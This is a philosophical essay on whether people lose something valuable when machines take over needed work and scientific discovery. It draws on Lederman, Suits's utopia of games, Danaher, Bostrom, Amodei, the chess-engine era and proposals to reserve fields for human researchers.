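People suffer a *loss in one respect* if they lose anything valuable, whatever they gain. They suffer a *loss on balance* if what they lose is worth more than what they gain. A loss is *beyond compensation* if no gain, however large, could make up for it. A family whose house burns down has lost something even if the insurance buys them a better house. If the insurer pays too little, they have also lost on balance. If a child died in the fire, most parents would say no payment could compensate them.

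People can be compensated for a loss even when what they lost can't be replaced. A family that loses its photographs can't replace them, but it may still be better off in a new house. So there are two ways to make good what people lose by delegating to machines. They might find the same kind of value somewhere else, or they might gain enough of other things to outweigh the loss.

### Needed work and a dying dialect

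Harvey Lederman denies that discovery is valuable in its own right, but he thinks service is. By service he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he says doing it makes our own lives go well. He takes the worry about losing it from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a factory manager promises that robots will end poverty and free everyone from degrading labour, and his engineer answers that there was something good in service.

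Lederman agrees with the engineer that the end of needed work would be a loss in one respect, but denies that it would be a loss on balance. He points out that most work is bad for the people who do it. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post praising "lying flat", by which he meant giving up steady work to read and do as he pleased. The post became popular with overworked young Chinese. Lederman also thinks that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss. He calls it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

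It is fair to call anyone who wants the suffering back narcissistic. Service is good only where somebody needs help, so it can't justify keeping people in need, any more than a firefighter's love of her job could justify arson. But she can be glad that there are no more fires and still miss being needed. The point about bad jobs is weaker, because Luo's wish to escape a factory doesn't show that he would have been happy to be of no use to anybody.

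Lederman compares this mixture of gain and loss to Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife grew up. The local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge, and every hundred yards of the path to one village's summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak the dialect, and they drive up the mountain too fast to name the places on the way. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this. Yet even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects to grieve for work in the same way, in a world that he accepts is better.

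The example shows that people can grieve for something without thinking that the change was bad overall. It is less useful for judging how large the loss of work would be. The young people of Val Camonica have lost the dialect but can still joke, argue and tell stories in Italian, whereas people without needed work would have no other needed work to turn to. Lederman also expects later generations not to share his grief, but that wouldn't show that they had lost nothing, since people who never learned the dialect don't miss it either.

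He says he most dreads no longer understanding humanity's shared projects well enough to feel part of them. This could happen to people who never worked in research. A nurse who follows the news from space telescopes has a small share in astronomy, and she would lose it if nobody could explain the machines' findings to her. A hobby wouldn't restore that share, because it would be her own project rather than one she has in common with everyone else.

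### Suits's utopia

Lederman thinks that people could still find purpose in projects they choose, an idea he takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, explain the definition's three parts. A game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has rules that forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. And the players accept the rules because they want to play. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could.

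Suits's hero is the Grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter, while the ants work and survive. The Grasshopper argues that the ideal of prudence is to become unnecessary, because prudent people give up good things only to get better ones, and ideally they would never have to give up anything. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his comparison of prudence to preventive medicine, which would also become unnecessary if it fully succeeded.

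Suits then imagines that it has succeeded. Machines read people's minds and supply whatever they want, including complete scientific knowledge. After a while people go back to doing things the hard way. In a passage quoted in *According to the Map, We've Only Gone Four Inches*, one of them builds houses by carpentry because it takes skill. Another ignores the science stored in the computers and does his own experiments. By Suits's definition, both are playing games. He concludes that playing games is the ideal of human existence, since it is what people would do if they had everything else.

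Hurka accepts the definition but not the conclusion, because he thinks understanding, love and pleasure are good too. The inference is also doubtful, because what people do once machines provide everything else need not be the best thing in their lives. Some of what the machines provide may be better.

Christopher Yorke also objects that we can't tell what these games would be. He thinks people with endless time would exhaust chess, and Suits rules out games that harm the players. John Danaher, who wrote with Sven Nyholm about achievement gaps, answers on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that people could move on to new games when old ones became dull. He adds that a game a machine has solved may still be too hard for any human to solve. These replies seem to answer the worry about boredom, but it is harder to say whether games could give people what they used to get from necessary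 work.

### Danaher, Bostrom and Amodei

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of work. He considers two futures (Futures Podcast, *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*). In one, people become cyborgs and might improve themselves enough to go on competing with machines. In the other, which he prefers, people retreat into the virtual and spend their lives on games and other pursuits where little is at stake, with or without a headset. In an earlier essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, he admitted there is something "less-than-idyllic" about a world in which machines cure diseases and make discoveries while people passively receive the benefits, and he offered games as the remedy.

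*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) also responds to critics who say that a life of games would be selfish and impoverished. The charge of selfishness is easy to answer if machines meet everyone's needs, because the players neglect nobody. The charge of impoverishment is more serious, since it concerns what the players themselves would lack.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom argues that machines could replace us in more than our jobs. Even parents might have to leave childcare to robots, because a robot would never lose its temper with a child. Lederman doubts this, since the value of caring for one another might outweigh our doing it worse. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves goals and give one another things to do. If a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice is no use to her. His singing isn't a game in Suits's sense,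 because there is no more efficient way to give her what she wants.

Such wants could preserve much of the service people do for each other in private life, but they don't extend easily to medicine or physics. The bride has a reason to want her brother, because she loves him, but a patient with malaria usually wants the best drug, whoever found it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is less worried about the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he says that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult task even if an AI could do it better and nobody paid them for it. Lederman quotes Amodei's remark that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless.

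They would have been wrong, but the comparison isn't enough to support Amodei's conclusion. When people gave up hunting, they took up farming, building and nursing, which other people needed just as much. This shows that one kind of needed work can replace another, not that people can do well without any. Amodei's point about relationships is better evidence, because many people already find more meaning in their families than in their jobs. But family members also depend on one another, and Bostrom's robot nanny would reduce that dependence too.

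### What a game leaves out

According to Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, curing a disease is good both for its result and because it is a success at something difficult. Games have only the second kind of value, since getting a ball into a hole makes nobody better off. This suggests that people could let machines produce results such as cures and get their own achievements from games, apparently without losing anything.

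But chosen obstacles seem to replace the effort in advancement without replacing the contribution. Suppose one surgeon performs difficult operations that save fifty people a year. Another performs the same operations just as skilfully on lifelike dummies, while a machine saves the fifty patients. The patients do equally well and the surgeons exercise the same abilities. Still, only the first surgeon can say that fifty people are alive because of her, and most surgeons would care about that very much. If only results and difficulty mattered, neither surgeon would have anything the other lacks, which is hard to believe.

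Games may not always replace the effort that machines make unnecessary. *Games and the Good* concedes that it isn't clear why we admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests, so physical difficulty may not be enough by itself. *Games and the Good Life* describes John Tasioulas's view that success in a game is worth something because play is independently good. If he is right, a scientist who is miserable working through problems machines have already solved gets little from it.

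However, games can contain some real advancement. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, and nearly all top jumpers now do the same. People had made a lasting improvement in human ability. *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (Yorke, 2018) emphasises that Suits valued games partly because they bring out abilities that ordinary life never calls on. A perfectionist could therefore be quite content with Suits's utopia, though someone who values service could not.

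### Chess after the engines

Chess shows what can happen to an intellectual activity after machines become much better at it than people. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Magnus Carlsen later reached the highest rating of any human player, 2882, but rating lists put the best engines about 700 points above that. By the usual formula for expected score, 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), Carlsen would get about 1.7 points from a hundred games against one of them. The comparison is rough, because people and engines earn their ratings against different opponents.

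People play more chess than ever, contrary to the prediction that nobody would bother once machines were better. The largest chess site, Chess.com, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, but Lichess, a free site that publishes its games, recorded roughly 90 million rated games a month in 2025. Engines don't account for all of the growth, since the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy also brought in players.

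As in Go, this depends a lot on the rules. Ordinary chess tournaments treat consulting an engine as cheating, which has preserved the contest by stopping players from delegating their moves. In correspondence chess, the international federation permits engines, and almost every top-level game now ends in a draw.

Chess players also used to make the discoveries about chess. They found new openings and argued for decades about whether certain endgames were wins. Engines now find or check most new openings, and computers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces. A commenter on Lederman's essay complained that the world championship has become less interesting because it depends so much on computer preparation. Some top players now prefer a version that shuffles the starting position so that they can't memorise openings. People still put effort into chess, but machines now do much of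 the inquiry. Those who hope that human science will survive as chess has should expect something similar.

### Reserving fields for people

If rules saved chess, perhaps similar rules could save some of science. Governments or research societies could bar machines from certain fields.

Withholding a machine's results so that people can find them for themselves would be indefensible wherever the results are urgently needed. Malaria kills over half a million people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a machine had a cure and we held it back for ten years so that human researchers could find their own, about five million people would die. Even if the delay gave 10,000 scientists a worthwhile decade, 500 people would die for each scientist who benefited. The value of discovery could not plausibly justify those deaths, and few malaria researchers would accept the delay.

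Leaving a proof unread does much less harm. If a machine proves a conjecture about prime numbers and mathematicians decide not to read the proof for twenty years, probably nobody will suffer. Some harm is possible, because pure mathematics sometimes turns out to be useful. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when it became the basis of widely used encryption methods. A reasonable rule would let anyone who needed the result read it, which would protect the public and still leave most problems for people to solve.

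A mathematician can decide on her own not to read a proof, but she loses the chance to tell others something new as soon as somebody else reads it. Keeping that chance requires an agreement that binds companies as well as mathematicians. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts shows how quickly one company can take the chance away.

A field reserved for humans by law might also feel pointless to the people working in it, because they would still know that a machine could do the work. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer who publicly demonstrates a machine before licensing it. In the model, the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative, so automation can make work less valuable before it eliminates any jobs. This result is theoretical, but it fits how many mathematicians reacted in 2026.

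Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines where forgetting might lead. His utopians decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and they ban the computers. Eventually everybody believes the work is necessary, although it is still only a game.

Reserving a field for people needn't involve such self-deception if everyone knows what the rule is for, but it does need volunteers. A mathematician who gladly works without a machine accepts the ban as a golfer accepts the rules of golf, but for one who only wants the answer, the ban is just an obstacle. It would therefore be better to keep machines out of particular journals, prizes and seminars, as tournaments do, than to ban them from a whole subject.

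### Finding what a machine already knows

When people solve a reserved problem, their solution is a discovery even if a machine had it first, because people discover things relative to what they and others know. Fleming would still have discovered penicillin for humanity if an alien had found it earlier and told nobody.

The evidence for a discovery can even be in print before anybody makes the discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others described the opposite changes in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. The papers were publicly available, but nobody seemed to have connected them. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

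A machine's unread proof is already in a file where people could look it up, unlike the connection Swanson found. How much a mathematician contributes by finding a proof herself depends on how easily people could have got it without her.

| Situation | Does she find it out herself? | Does anyone else know it? | What would people lack without her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have studied the machine's proof | Yes, if she avoids reading it | Yes | Nothing |
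| The machine's proof exists, but nobody has read it | Yes | No | Only what they could get by opening the file |
| The machine could prove it, but nobody has asked | Yes | No | The proof, until somebody asks |
| No machine can prove it | Yes | No | The proof, until another person finds it |

All four are discoveries for her, and another person already knows the answer only in the first. But she adds less to what people know the easier it would be to get the answer another way. In the second situation, she might only save someone an afternoon's reading. A reserved field is therefore better off if machines haven't attempted its problems than if they have solved them and locked the answers away.

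### Machines for results, people for understanding

Most research will probably not have such rules. A more promising arrangement is for people to choose the aims, machines to supply the results, and people to work at understanding them. Patients then get cures without delay, and scientists still have difficult work to do.

Hurka's rough model of the value of knowledge suggests how much this could preserve. Each fact a person knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other fact it helps to explain. Seven unconnected facts are worth 7. Suppose instead that one of them explains two others, and each of those explains two more. The first fact then helps to explain all six others and is worth 7, the next two are worth 3 each, and the last four are worth 1 each, for a total of 17. A student who sees that seven of a machine's results fit together in this way gains 10 units more than one who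 only memorises them, and those 10 units don't depend on who found the facts.

Hurka measures achievement in the same way, with goals in place of facts and means in place of explanations. A researcher who reaches seven goals arranged like this, all by her own work, also scores 17. If a machine takes over the four lowest goals, she achieves only three, worth 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why sharing work with a machine may preserve all the understanding and still lose much of the achievement. She can recover it by using the time saved to take on a larger project, as astronomers did when they no longer had to calculate by hand. This requires larger projects in which her part is still difficult.

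The arrangement also leaves people some ways to serve others. Someone who works through a machine's proof and explains it to her colleagues gives them something they need, and the nurse who follows astronomy needs people or machines to explain it. If machines become better at explaining, teachers will be less necessary, but the nurse will find it easier to keep up. Lederman's fear of losing touch with shared projects is therefore easier to relieve than his grief over losing needed work, as long as machines produce results that people can understand and people make the effort to understand them.

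Choosing the aims may remain a human role for longer than explaining does. A machine might predict which disease people would decide to attack first, but the decision is partly about what they want to do together, so they can keep making it however good the prediction is. They would have to take it seriously, though, because a committee that approves every item on a machine's list is making the decision in name only.
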